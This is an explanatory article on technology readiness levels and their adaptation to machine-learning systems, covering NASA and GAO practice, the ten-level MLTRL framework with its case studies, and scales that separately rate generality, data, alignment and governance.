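# Technology Readiness Levels and Lifecycle Testing for Machine-Learning Systems

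## What readiness levels are, and why machine learning is hard to rate

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a nine-point scale that describes how far a technology has come from a scientific idea to proven use. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported a basic principle. At level 9, the finished system has worked in its intended setting. Space agencies, defence departments and research funders use the scale to compare very different technologies and to decide when a project should get its next, larger round of funding. More recently, engineers have begun to rate machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This difference makes the ratings harder to trust.

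### Where the scale came from

NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first version of the readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which the agency did not formally define until 1989, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The top level was a successful test in space. During the 1990s NASA moved to nine levels, adding levels for the finished system and its record in service. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a short white paper by a member of the agency's Advanced Concepts Office, is the standard description. It gives each level a paragraph, an example and a rough idea of its cost.

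The US military adopted the scale next. The Air Force Research Laboratory was already using it when Congress's audit agency, the GAO, studied how 23 new technologies had been incorporated into weapons and commercial products. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) recommended that the Secretary of Defense adopt the scale, or something like it, across the department. In 2001 the Pentagon endorsed the levels for major new programmes. The European Union wrote them into Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, and its successor programme often uses them to decide which projects may apply. The European wording is looser than the original. Mankins's level 7 calls for a prototype working in space, while the European version calls for one working in an "operational environment", which might be a factory or a hospital ward.

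### The nine levels

In 1999, GAO illustrated the scale with an imaginary aircraft radio. Its account skips levels 1, 2 and 4, so the table's steps for those levels are invented to fit Mankins's definitions.

| Level | What it takes | The radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has observed and reported the basic principles | Physicists publish measurements of a new material that amplifies weak signals |
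| 2 | Someone has proposed an application, still speculative | An engineer suggests a cockpit radio built around the material |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory tests support the critical function | Calculations and tests of one circuit back up the idea |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory | The team connects the circuit to a tuner and feeds in artificial signals |
| 5 | Components work with realistic supporting parts in a relevant environment | Hand-built versions of all the parts, wired together on plywood, work as a radio |
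| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment | A generic radio, not yet adapted to any aircraft, works under test |
| 7 | A prototype close to the final system works in the operational environment | The radio, in a case like the final one, works aboard a stand-in aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualifying tests | The final radio works in the intended cockpit alongside the other equipment |
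| 9 | The finished system has succeeded in real missions | The radio works on the aircraft through several test missions |

As the levels in the table rise, the object under test becomes more like the product, and the surroundings become more like the place of use. Engineers call the rough assembly at levels 4 and 5 a breadboard. Progress through the levels usually takes years. NASA's example of fast progress is the chevron, the saw-toothed rim that reduces noise on some jet engine nozzles. It went from concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years.

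The operational environment is the real setting, with real users and live conditions. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines a relevant environment as a test setting that reproduces the most important and most stressful features of the real one. Someone has to decide which features those are. GAO's hypothetical radio reached level 6 in a laboratory. Mankins held that a radiator designed to cool a spacecraft with liquid droplets could reach level 6 only by flying on the Space Shuttle or the space station, because microgravity, vacuum and heat together determine whether it works. The two ratings are compatible if a laboratory can reproduce whatever might make a radio fail. Both therefore depend on knowing, before the test, what might go wrong.

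### How assessors arrive at a number

A technology readiness assessment produces the rating. GAO divides it into five steps: plan the assessment and choose an independent team, identify the critical technologies, assess each one, write the report, and use the findings.

Most of the judgement goes into choosing the critical technologies, which many agencies call critical technology elements. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and if the system needs it to meet its performance requirements within the planned cost and schedule. The team usually starts from a work breakdown structure, a chart that splits the end product into smaller and smaller parts, and asks two sets of questions about each part. The technical questions include whether the technology has been modified or is meant to run in an environment it was not designed for. The programmatic questions include whether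 gaps in understanding could significantly affect cost, schedule or performance. A part goes on the initial list if at least one answer in each set is yes.

Leaving a critical technology off the list can undermine the rest of a readiness assessment. When the US Navy assessed its Columbia-class missile submarine in 2015, it omitted several, and GAO later concluded that the Navy had understated the programme's technical risk. Officials tend to overlook familiar technologies with a good record in service, which GAO calls heritage technologies, even when the new programme will use them in a different form or place.

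The team then collects evidence for each item on the list, including test reports, drawings, analyses and interviews with the officials who ran the tests. The evidence has to cover the test conditions as well as the result. At level 5, for example, assessors expect an account of how the relevant environment differed from the expected operational one and what problems came up. For software at level 4, GAO accepts a stand-alone prototype that has processed fully representative data sets. If the evidence is thin, the team asks for more, and if the test was too unlike real operation, it can decline to give a number. Where a programme has dozens of critical technologies and the team groups them, each group takes the level of its least mature member, not the average. Most adaptations of the scale have kept this minimum rule.

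According to GAO, a readiness assessment describes maturity at one point in time. It does not assign a level of risk to the project or measure whether the project will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals.

### Why level 6 matters to the Pentagon

In US defence programmes, the most important threshold is level 6, which is tied to a decision called Milestone B. That decision admits a major programme to engineering and manufacturing development, the phase in which contractors design the weapon itself and the government commits large sums. A failed test after this point delays a programme with a price and a delivery date, whereas earlier failures are a normal part of laboratory work on a modest budget.

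As GAO described the law in 2020, the official in charge had to certify, based on an independent review, that the programme's technology had worked in a relevant environment. Under the more recent wording in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the official confirms only that this was among the factors considered. Neither version mentions a readiness level. The department's own practice equates a demonstration in a relevant environment with level 6, as Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues (2021) explain in *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs*. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, gives the same threshold in its guidance, *TMaF Overview* (2025).

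In 1999 the Air Force Research Laboratory considered level 6 an acceptable risk only for an earlier phase and wanted level 7 for this one. GAO also recommended a standard equivalent to level 7, and found that most of the leading commercial firms it visited waited for level 8 before putting a new technology into a product.

### What a machine-learning system consists of

A doorbell camera can alert a household when a person comes to the door. To build this feature, its maker collects many photographs, and people give each one a label, the correct answer for that case, which here is "person" or "no person". A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs mostly match the labels. The photographs used for this are the training data. The maker keeps others back as test data, and the model's score on them is a good estimate of how well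 it will do on new photographs like them.

The model is a small part of what the household buys. The system also includes the camera, the software that compresses the image, the network, the phone app, and the person who glances at the alert or ignores it. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) put this at the centre of their adaptation of the scale, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. They complain that developers typically train and test a model on a handful of curated datasets, apart from the system it will join and the people who will use it. Under the minimum rule, which they adopt, an excellent model with an unreliable supply of data gets the rating of the data supply.

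The lifecycle of a machine-learning system starts with collecting and labelling data. Teams then train and test a model, build it into the product, release it, monitor and update it, and eventually withdraw it. They often return to earlier stages, for example to retrain the model on new data or to collect data again after a disappointing trial.

Engineers verify and validate a system as they build it. Verification checks whether the product meets its specification, for example whether a camera recognises 95 percent of visitors and sends an alert within two seconds. Validation checks whether the product meets its users' needs. A camera can meet its specification and still annoy a household that wanted to hear about strangers but gets an alert every time the children come home. Machine-learning practitioners also use the term "validation data" for the examples with which they choose between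 candidate models, which has little to do with validation in the engineer's sense.

### Why a rating may not last

A readiness rating stays useful only if a technology that worked when it was assessed keeps working as long as nobody changes it. This is a reasonable assumption for most of the technologies NASA had in mind. Mankins wrote that development ends with the last small fixes after launch, within 30 days or so, and that an upgraded engine would start over at whatever lower level was appropriate. In NASA's fuel cell example, an engineer's major improvement starts at level 1, while the existing design stays at 9. In both cases, the reason for a new rating is that someone changed the technology.

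A learned model can get worse with no alteration at all. Write $P_t(x)$ for the share of cases at time $t$ that have input $x$, and $e_t(x)$ for the probability that the model's answer to that input is wrong at that time. The overall error rate is

$$R_t = \sum_x P_t(x)\, e_t(x).$$

The model itself does not vary with $t$. The error rate can rise anyway, because either factor on the right can change.

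Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, $P_t(x)$. Suppose the doorbell's model is right on 95 percent of daylight photographs and 70 percent of dark ones, and that 90 percent of the test photographs were taken in daylight. It scores 92.5 percent on the test. In December, when half the callers come after dark, its accuracy falls to 82.5 percent because more of the photographs are dark, even though its accuracy on each kind of photograph is unchanged.

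Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the correct output. For example, a phone's spam filter has learned that a text message about a small customs fee on a parcel is usually genuine. Fraudsters then copy the wording, and most messages with that exact text are now scams. The correct answer has changed for the same input, so $e_t(x)$ goes up for that message. Concept drift is harder to detect than data drift, which may show in the inputs alone, because it often stays hidden until somebody learns the true labels.

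Hardware deteriorates too, but an engineer can inspect a seal for wear and usually knows roughly how long it should last. The spam filter is bit for bit identical to the one that passed its tests, so inspecting it cannot show that its performance has declined. Ordinary software is a closer comparison, since it also breaks when something around it changes, but its developers can usually write down which inputs it must handle. For a learned model, that list is only implicit in the training data, and nobody can read it directly.

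GAO's guidance on changed surroundings assumes that a programme has moved the technology. It says that a technology mature in one environment may be less mature in another, and tells assessors to look again after a move. A manager decides on a move and can report it, but evenings get darker and fraudsters copy messages without any such decision. GAO's description of the environment for information technology also omits the content of the data. It lists formats, structures, schemas, data rates and latency, all of which could stay constant while the content of the messages changed completely.

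This also weakens the idea of a relevant environment. The droplet radiator's engineers could name the conditions that mattered, but the doorbell's makers may not know that darkness matters until users complain, and they may later find that snow or Halloween costumes matter too. Lavin and colleagues ask teams at level 6 to check how a model performs when deployment data differ from development data, but a team can check only the differences it has thought of.

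As early as 1995, Mankins's white paper listed a new artificial intelligence tool in operation at mission control in Houston among its examples of level 9. The paper treated the tool the same way as the hardware examples listed with it.

Anyone applying the scale to machine learning has to decide what to test and when, because a system that passes before release may later stop meeting the standard without warning. It is also unclear whether a readiness level predicts anything. GAO argued in 1999 that a technology's level can predict what will happen to a product that includes it. In 2022 a Pentagon office that manages technology projects concluded, according to Defense Acquisition (2025), that readiness levels missed important reasons why technologies do or do not reach the forces. A technology could rate high and still have no funded requirement behind it, or be impractical for its intended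 users.

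## Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, level by level

Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) is a ten-level version of NASA's scale for systems that learn from data. It sets out the work, data and code quality expected at each level, and the review a project must pass before it moves on. The last level covers monitoring and updating after release.

Lavin and Renard sketched the scheme in a 2020 workshop paper, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, while both worked at the company Augustus Intelligence. Lavin and colleagues published the full version in *Nature Communications* in October 2022. Its fifteen authors came from companies such as Spotify and Nvidia, several universities and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They consider NASA's own process excessive for most software, but think machine-learning teams iterate quickly and release too soon.

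### The ten levels

| Level | Work | Data | Code | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 First principles | Reading, mathematics, hypotheses | None required, but a plan for getting it | None expected | The head of the research team alone |
| 1 Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on particular properties of a model | A sample, real or synthetic | Research code: rough but organised | Members of the research team |
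| 2 Proof of principle | Experiments in a simulated testbed; a formal list of research requirements | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Research code | Checks that earlier claims hold and that the results are reproducible |
| 3 System development | Rebuilding the code so that others can use and extend it | Mostly as at level 2, with some set aside for testing | Prototype code, with tests | Colleagues from applied AI and engineering join |
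| 4 Proof of concept | Quick demonstrations in possible applications | Real data from the intended use | Prototype code | Researchers, engineers, subject experts and product managers |
| 5 Machine-learning capability | Making the model a module of a larger process; handover to the product side | As at level 4, in pipelines that more people can share | Prototype code | Checks that stakeholders agree on the product requirements |
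| 6 Application development | Engineering for one or more chosen uses | Extra data, including data from other sources, to probe robustness | Product code, with comprehensive tests | Checks code, product requirements and legal compliance |
| 7 Integrations | Connecting the module to existing production systems | Test suites, and rules for who manages and secures the data | Product code | Checks data pipelines and test suites |
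| 8 Mission-ready | Testing the final system under expected conditions | Automatic logs of incoming data and model performance | Product code in its final form | Representatives of all stakeholders |
| 9 Deployment | Monitoring and updating | Live data, logged with the model's outputs | Product code; any change goes back to level 7 or earlier | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals |

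Lavin and colleagues specify what the reviewers must check at levels 2, 5, 6 and 7, but not who the reviewers are. The panel generally widens as the project advances.

### From idea to prototype

Level 0, which has no counterpart on NASA's scale, covers theoretical work that does not yet need data, such as a new optimisation algorithm that might later serve many purposes. At level 1 the aim is speed. Lavin and colleagues discourage full test coverage at this level, but they want code, models and datasets versioned from the start so that someone can later reconstruct an experiment.

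At level 2 the team writes its first formal requirements, each with a way to verify and validate it. Projects often split here, with one branch moving on to an application and the other returning to research. At level 3 the code must be clean enough for a new group of developers to take over, although the programmers still expect to rewrite or scrap it before it reaches a product.

Few companies start at level 0. A team that adopts an off-the-shelf model for recognising objects could start at level 3, according to the 2022 paper (level 4 in the 2020 version). Once a project has started, it must not skip any levels. Lavin and colleagues say the industry's default is to take a pretrained model, adjust it on the company's own data and release it, which amounts to skipping levels 5 to 7.

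### Real data and the handover to product

A team can reach level 4 with synthetic data but needs real data from the intended use to pass it. Lavin and colleagues require this even when the team can reliably check that its synthetic data follow the same distribution as the real data. They reason that demonstrations on real data expose specific differences between clean research data and noisy data.

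The team also builds a trial version of the pipeline that will carry data from its source to the model. Besides the benchmark accuracy that researchers usually report, a level 4 team reports computing costs and something users would notice, such as the number of wrong suggestions near the top of a recommendation list. At many organisations, product managers first see the project at this level, and the main decision is whether to develop an application. Teams commonly pause a project here until they have the money or staff to continue.

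Level 5 is the handover from research to product. The technology must now be a "capability", meaning something a product can use. A method for estimating depth from pairs of images is a technique, whereas a mobile robot that produces depth images from its own sensors has a capability. A mixed working group takes over from the machine-learning specialists, who must share what they know through demonstrations, example scripts or a programming interface. Reviewers check that the team has completed every test it promised at level 2 and go through a first draft of the product requirements.

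Lavin and colleagues want this review to be hard to pass, because approval commits the organisation to paying for a product. Many projects with good research results never get that funding, and managers of new technologies call this gap between research and product the valley of death.

Level 6 is mostly software engineering. The team also decides where the model will run, such as on a phone or in a data centre, since this limits which models are practical. To check robustness, the team collects data from other sources, as well as inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. The review must cover privacy and security law.

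### Integration, and the decision to release

At level 7 the module joins the organisation's existing systems. Lavin and colleagues consider the stage too risky to leave to software engineers alone, because a model can carry assumptions that nobody has written down. They want infrastructure engineers and applied AI engineers to work together on four kinds of test:

- tests of critical scenarios and of slices of the data, such as photographs taken after dark;
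- a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases on which the team scores each successive version of the model;
- metamorphic tests, which check that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should when a tester alters the input in a known way;
- data intervention tests, which look for errors in the data at several points along the pipeline.

The last of these replaces the common shortcut of treating a good model score as proof that the data are sound. Lavin and colleagues recommend that the level 7 review use a scorecard such as the ML Testing Rubric from engineers at Google.

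Level 8 ends with a decision on whether and when to release the system, which is now in its final form. The team tries it in a shadow deployment, which runs the model on live data without acting on its output, and in a canary release, which gives it to a small share of users before the rest. Reviewers go through every technical and product requirement and the evidence for each. In Lavin and Renard's version, they also ask what the worst that could happen is and how the team has prepared for it.

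Lavin and colleagues accept that no team can foresee every problem with real data. A supplier may change a file format without warning, or an outside event may change how customers behave. Teams do the shadow run partly to see how badly the model reacts to such problems.

### Monitoring at level 9

Teams at level 9 watch for data drift, concept drift and faults in the data, and they write the drift tests well before release. When correct answers arrive promptly, the system scores its own outputs continuously. Often they arrive late, so the team logs each output and scores it afterwards. The team also checks for differences between the training data and the data the system receives in service, and gives users a direct way to report problems to the researchers.

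Owners and other stakeholders repeat the level 9 review indefinitely, at intervals that suit the product, and they can send parts of the system back to an earlier level.

### How the numbers compare with NASA's

The same level number can mean different things on the MLTRL and NASA scales. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), which merges the two scales with a third, matches MLTRL's level 2 with NASA's level 3, and MLTRL's level 4, which uses real data, with NASA's level 5. Reading an MLTRL level in this range as a NASA level would therefore underestimate a project's progress.

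At higher levels, an MLTRL rating can overstate a system's maturity relative to NASA's scale. NASA's level 7 requires a prototype in the operational environment, whereas MLTRL does not clearly require live operation until the shadow tests at level 8. A model that has passed all its integration tests may therefore be rated MLTRL 7 without having processed a live case.

The two scales differ most at level 9. A technology reaches level 9 on NASA's scale by succeeding in real missions, but on MLTRL it only has to be released with monitoring in place, so a model could be at level 9 on its first day in service. The top level of Vasquez and colleagues' own scale requires both a record of sustained operation and a working system for monitoring and retraining. They would leave a system launched without monitoring at level 8.

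### Reviews and TRL Cards

Each level ends with a gated review that a project must pass before it moves up. The team presents its results against its requirements, and the reviewers either approve the move or list the remaining tasks, preferably in quantitative terms. After an approval, the team spends a day or two going over what went wrong. The reviewers also go through an ethics checklist written by their organisation. Lavin and colleagues repeat the checklist at every level because the people at the reviews keep changing. They want the most serious ethical discussion at level 7, when there are test results to discuss and the release date is not yet close.

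Each project has a record called a TRL Card. It lists the project's owners and reviewers, its level, and the versions of its code, model and data. It also records things developers usually don't write down, such as assumptions, known biases and edge cases. Google's model cards are short public descriptions of models that serve a similar purpose for outside users, but a TRL Card is longer and sits on an internal wiki.

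Lavin and colleagues published a sample card for a system that helps pathologists examine slides of brain tissue. The card places the system at level 4 and reports that it classifies the five main types of brain cancer with an accuracy above 0.97, at about one second per slide. It also lists the assumption that training and production images come from exactly the same sensors, and the need to retrain the whole model if the imaging source changes. A hospital with a different scanner would need this information more than the accuracy figure. The sample is at least partly a mock-up, since it names "S. Wozniak / S. Jobs" as product owner and reviewer.

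### Risk scores in the requirements

GAO keeps readiness and risk apart. MLTRL brings risk into the requirements document, where Lavin and colleagues give each requirement a score:

$$\text{risk} = p(\text{failure}) \times \text{value},$$

where the value is a whole number from 1 to 10. Suppose the doorbell's maker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the camera will miss its accuracy target after dark, and gives that requirement a value of 8. Its risk is 2.4. A requirement to send alerts within two seconds, with a 10 percent chance of failure and a value of 5, scores 0.5. The maker should spend more of its testing time on darkness.

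The score is easy to calculate, but Lavin and colleagues give no method for estimating the probability of failure, and a condition nobody thought of gets no score. The short value scale can also rank rare disasters too low. A 1 percent chance of the worst possible failure scores 0.1, half the score of a 20 percent chance of the most trivial one, so a team that tests strictly in order of score would test for the trivial failure first.

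### Switchbacks

A switchback is a planned return of a component to a lower level, after which it must pass the reviews again. Retraining a model on more data and carrying on is not a switchback, because the component keeps its level. Lavin and colleagues criticise NASA's scale and most project management for treating such returns as failures to avoid. They describe three kinds of switchback.

A *discovery switchback* follows a technical surprise. For example, a team may find that its image-recognition algorithm works well only with a certain class of camera. If the product will ship with a cheaper camera, the algorithm goes from level 6 back to level 3, and the team has to prove the concept again on that camera.

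In a *review switchback*, reviewers send a component back to an earlier level, often for business reasons such as a shift in funding. The move is commonly from level 6 or 7 to level 4.

An *embedded switchback* is part of the process from the start. One runs from level 4 to level 2, so that researchers can improve a method while the rest of the project continues. The most demanding one applies after release, when any change to a component of the deployed version sends it back to an earlier level, where it must pass the integration tests again. That level is 7 or earlier in the paper's description of level 9, and 4 in its list of embedded switchbacks. The two are compatible, but the paper gives no rule for choosing between them.

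Read literally, the rule also covers routine retraining, because a retrained model is a changed component. Under the minimum rule, the doorbell would then drop to level 7 every time its maker retrained the model, and a product with a model retrained every night would hardly ever be at level 9. Lavin and colleagues do not say whether they intend this.

Drift does not trigger the rule, so someone has to notice the decline in performance, either in the monitoring data or at the next periodic review, and recommend a switchback.

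A component cannot go back to a level it never went through. According to Lavin and colleagues, most projects start at around level 4, and a team that has never done the earlier research may not have the skills to do it.

### The meteor cameras, from level 1 to level 9

Lavin and colleagues trace five projects through the levels. They give the fullest account of Cameras for Allsky Meteor Surveillance, a project NASA established in 2010 that points hundreds of ordinary security cameras at the night sky. At first, scientists collected the hard disks, worked out each object's path by hand and decided whether it was a meteor. In 2017 the Frontier Development Lab, a research programme that works with NASA and the European Space Agency, set out to automate this work.

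The account starts at level 1, where the team studied other sources of light at night, including satellites, clouds, aircraft and the eyes of cats looking into the cameras. The team used what it learned to design the model. At levels 2 and 3, it built a rough version of the whole pipeline before improving any one part, so that reviewers could comment early.

At level 4 the team trained models on the real recordings. The panel of researchers, engineers, scientists and product managers pushed for comparisons with existing methods and helped deal with imbalanced data, in which some types of cases are much rarer than others. Lavin and colleagues think the team would probably have missed these points without reviewers from other fields.

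At level 5 the team opened a website where anyone could see the previous night's meteors and check the model's classifications. User requests then drove the work at level 6, which included a new way of varying the training images and a second version of the site, built by citizen scientists. Members of the public were therefore checking the model's output three levels before the framework calls for shadow tests.

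At level 7, the team fitted the new software into a camera system that partner organisations had been developing for years. At level 8, they tried active learning, a technique for making use of unlabelled data. Using a decade of unlabelled recordings slightly improved the model's scores on the deployment tests. The team still sent the technique back to level 7 and saved it for the next version so that the rest of the system could go ahead.

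At level 9 the system needs continual monitoring because weather, smoke and clouds alter the view. New locations also cause new problems. For example, the Australian and New Zealand stations misclassify fireflies and other insects as meteors. The system can send uncertain cases to the project's scientists.

### A project that started in the middle

The recycling project is a mobile app that recognises and sorts rubbish. It started at level 4 because it used an off-the-shelf image-recognition model and an earlier project had already built the training pipeline. Rubbish is so varied, and labelling it so error-prone, that the team did not think it could build a reliable dataset from real photographs alone. It also generated synthetic images, controlling the lighting, camera settings, backgrounds, and number and position of objects.

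TRL Cards from earlier stages had already indicated that the data was imbalanced. At level 6 the team ran statistical tests to compare synthetic images with real ones, and at level 7 it wrote tests to check for the expected biases once the app was running. At level 8 it added shadow tests, along with automated tests for a range of mobile devices.

The app chains several models together, with user input between them. If the first model gets slightly worse, the user's input may hide the loss until an unusual image makes the whole app fail. A team that watched only the final result would learn of the problem late, so it makes sense to test each component separately.

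The level 5 review is supposed to confirm that the team has completed the tests it defined at level 2. This project started at a later level, so it is unclear how the review would apply that requirement. Lavin and colleagues explain why the project could bypass levels 0, 1 and 3 but do not mention level 2.

### How far the case reports can be trusted

Lavin and colleagues describe their approach as proven and say that the examples demonstrate its efficacy. The examples are weaker evidence than that, because they come from the team's own projects and have no comparison group. According to its data statement, the paper includes no new data.

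Many of the paper's claims are about what would have happened without the framework. According to the paper, the meteor team would probably not have had early feedback from users, and other processes overlook the need for a demonstration tool like the team's website. That may be right, but plenty of teams build demonstration websites without a readiness scale, and an astronomy project with keen amateur followers had an obvious reason to build one. A comparison of similar projects with and without the framework, on measures such as delays or faults found after release, could have tested the claim.

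The meteor project also has a timing problem, because its machine-learning work began in 2017, three years before the framework was first published. Unless the team was already using an unpublished draft, someone must have assigned levels to the early work afterwards. Lavin and colleagues also report that the camera network has grown sixfold and led to the discovery of ten new meteor showers. They credit the automation with large efficiency gains, but their account gives no way to separate the effect of the automation from that of the reviews and cards.

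All five projects reached the product stage or were well on their way. Lavin and colleagues say that teams commonly pause projects after level 4, but they describe no such case and don't count the projects that used the framework and failed. They also give no accuracy figure for the recycling app and don't report how long any project spent at each level, even though they recommend that organisations analyse these times.

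The case reports show that the level descriptions can fit very different kinds of work, including a project that connects machine learning to a million-line particle physics simulator. They also show switchbacks in use. In a factory inspection system, the balance between false alarms and missed defects changed markedly between sites, so the team added a check for this to its automated tests.

The paper is more careful elsewhere, comparing the framework to a pilot's checklist, "not autopilot", and saying that it may be overkill for simple uses. A checklist can be worth having without a controlled trial, especially if the checklist is cheap. But ten levels of reviews, documents and changing panels are not cheap, so an organisation has good reason to ask what it will get for the money.

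### Use by other groups

Other groups have taught the framework and borrowed from it. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) drew on it and six other scales to design one for spacecraft that make their own decisions. They worked for a group set up jointly by the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. Their level 7 calls for a strategy on how to obtain, manage, use and secure data, in almost the same words as MLTRL's level 7. They did not adopt MLTRL's level 0, which none of the other scales they compared has.

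Mayo Clinic Laboratories uses the framework in a teaching exercise in which readers choose a health-care system's level from its model card. The correct answer is level 4. This suggests that people outside the original group find the scale useful for explaining maturity, but no independent study appears to have tested whether projects that follow it turn out better.

Vasquez and colleagues found it hard to use MLTRL to rate AI projects from written descriptions alone, because it depends on internal documents, such as requirements, test records and review decisions, that outsiders rarely see. Someone inside the organisation can check a claim that a system is at level 7, but a customer usually has to trust the developer.

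## Scales that also rate generality, data, people and institutions

MLTRL changes what a project must do at each level, but it still gives the project a single number. That number may not show that a doorbell camera works well in daylight but badly after dark, or that it depends on photographs its maker had no right to use. Several groups have therefore proposed rating such things separately, though they disagree about what to rate and how to turn the ratings into a decision.

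### Generality: the European Commission's charts

A cleaning robot's readiness level depends on how much it has to do. Robot vacuum cleaners that roam the floor are at level 9 and are used in many homes. A robot that also picked things up, put them back and wiped the walls while people and pets moved around it would rate far lower.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and their co-authors developed charts that plot an AI technology's readiness against its generality. *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) introduced the charts, and *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) updated them and added more technologies.

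Each chart has levels of generality along the bottom and the nine TRLs up the side. The assessors first divide a technology into levels from narrow to broad, usually based on how the field developed. Each level includes everything in the level below it. They then give each level the TRL of the best system anywhere, because they expect competitors to copy digital technology quickly. If the evidence is unclear, they give a range. A panel of experts comments on the draft. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call this panel independent, although ten of the sixteen experts in the first edition worked at the same university in Valencia as Hernández-Orallo.

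Their chart for machine translation in the second edition has five levels:

| Level of generality | What the technology does | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a human translator work faster | 9 |
| 2 | Translates, while a human edits the text before, during or afterwards | 9 |
| 3 | Translates with no human help, at low quality | 9 |
| 4 | Translates with no human help, at high quality, in restricted subject areas | 1 to 3 |
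| 5 | Translates with no human help, at high quality, on any subject | 1 |

Machine translation could correctly have been rated either TRL 9 or TRL 1, depending on the level of generality considered. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues read a steep drop in readiness as generality increases, like the one after level 3, as a sign that the next step needs basic research. A flat curve at middling TRLs may mean instead that safety, ease of use or public attitudes are holding the technology back. The ratings date from the early 2020s, and machine translation has improved a great deal since.

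The charts slope downwards partly by construction. Let $G_1 \subset G_2 \subset G_3$ be the sets of tasks at successive levels, and let $R(G)$ be the highest TRL that any system has reached on the whole of $G$. Then

$$R(G_1) \ge R(G_2) \ge R(G_3),$$

because a system that handles the broader set also handles the narrower one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues present it as a result that narrow technologies reach higher TRLs than general ones. Under their method the curve could never have risen, so the useful information is where it falls and how far.

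How steeply a chart drops depends on how the assessors define the levels, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting one level into three may turn a steep drop into a gradual one. In the translation chart, the first three levels differ mainly in how much the human does, not in generality. The team kept them because the field already used them.

Some technologies also don't fit on a single line from narrow to broad. The face-recognition chart puts recognition in crowds at level 3, equal accuracy across demographic groups at level 4 and recognition of people in medical masks at level 5. A phone that recognises its masked owner meets the requirement added at level 5 but not those added at levels 3 and 4, so it can't be assigned a level. The self-driving chart uses the car industry's six levels of automation. On that chart, a lane-keeping system might count as level 4 on a well-lit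 motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in rain or fog.

Specifying the breadth of the task also matters for research funding. Many funding calls require a particular TRL, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that this tempts applicants to solve a simplified problem in one carefully chosen domain. The project then reaches the required level, but its methods may not work elsewhere.

### Data readiness

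Neil Lawrence's *Data Readiness Levels* (2017) proposes a separate scale for datasets, with three bands. Band C is about access, meaning whether the data exist and whether the team is allowed to use them and able to load them. Its lowest level is for data that people have only heard about. Band B is about whether the data faithfully record what the team thinks they record, which the team checks by looking into missing values, noise and odd codes. Band A is about whether the data suit a particular question, so a dataset can be in band A for one purpose but not for another. The doorbell maker's photographs, for example, may be good enough for detecting people but useless for telling residents from strangers.

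Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer (2019), in *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning based Innovations*, brought data into the rating of whole projects. They started from the READINESSnavigator, a software tool for innovators and investors that tracks whether a team can make a product and whether anyone will buy it. Its technology levels suited physical goods, so they replaced the manufacturing criteria with six dimensions:

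- how well the team has specified the task;
- how mature the learning algorithm is;
- whether the data exist and the team can get them;
- whether the team understands the data's format and quality;
- whether it may legally use the data;
- whether it has captured the expert knowledge the task needs.

The project's overall level is the lowest of the six. This extends the minimum rule from a system's parts to its qualities. However, Vasquez and colleagues point out that the dimensions' scales range from five levels to nine. A 5 might be the top of one scale and the middle of another, so the lowest number is hard to interpret unless someone first converts the levels to a common scale.

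### Alignment, governance and the people who use the system

Vasquez and colleagues reported that the defence experts they interviewed considered TRLs an ineffective measure for AI. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) proposes an AI Readiness Level for national security that sets minimum standards on five criteria, including data readiness. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) revises the five criteria for combat systems and acknowledges a difficulty with each.

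| Criterion | What assessors ask | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commanders' goals, the rules of engagement and the law? | Complete assurance is probably impossible, so someone must decide how much is enough |
| Justified confidence | Do tests in varied and stressful conditions give good reason to trust it? | A safety-critical system may need thousands of simulated missions |
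| Governance | Who oversees the system, tracks its versions and can shut it down? | Formal procedures can turn into box-ticking |
| Data readiness | Do the training and test data cover the conditions it will meet? | Combat data are scarce, and simulated data may mislead |
| Human readiness | Do operators and commanders know when to rely on it and when not to? | Assessors' judgements are subjective, and operators can train fully only when the system is almost finished |

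Several of these would be easy to miss in a test of the technology alone. Under governance, for example, assessors check that the contract lets the military inspect and update the model. Under data readiness, a drone trained only on summer images would rate low for winter operations, even if it had flown perfectly in summer.

Browne and Bailey consider a system fully ready, the equivalent of TRL 9, only if it is satisfactory on all five criteria. In an urgent case, they would let commanders deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided the commanders know about the shortfall and take steps to limit the harm. A low score on alignment or confidence should normally stop deployment. Browne and Bailey do not yet define a pass mark for alignment or specific indicators for governance, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a system had passed.

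The evidence that these criteria catch something TRLs miss comes from hypothetical systems. Browne and colleagues applied their scale to these systems and found that many with high TRLs did poorly on it. According to Vasquez and colleagues, some at TRL 9 scored as low as 1. These results show that the two scales can disagree, but not how often real systems have such gaps.

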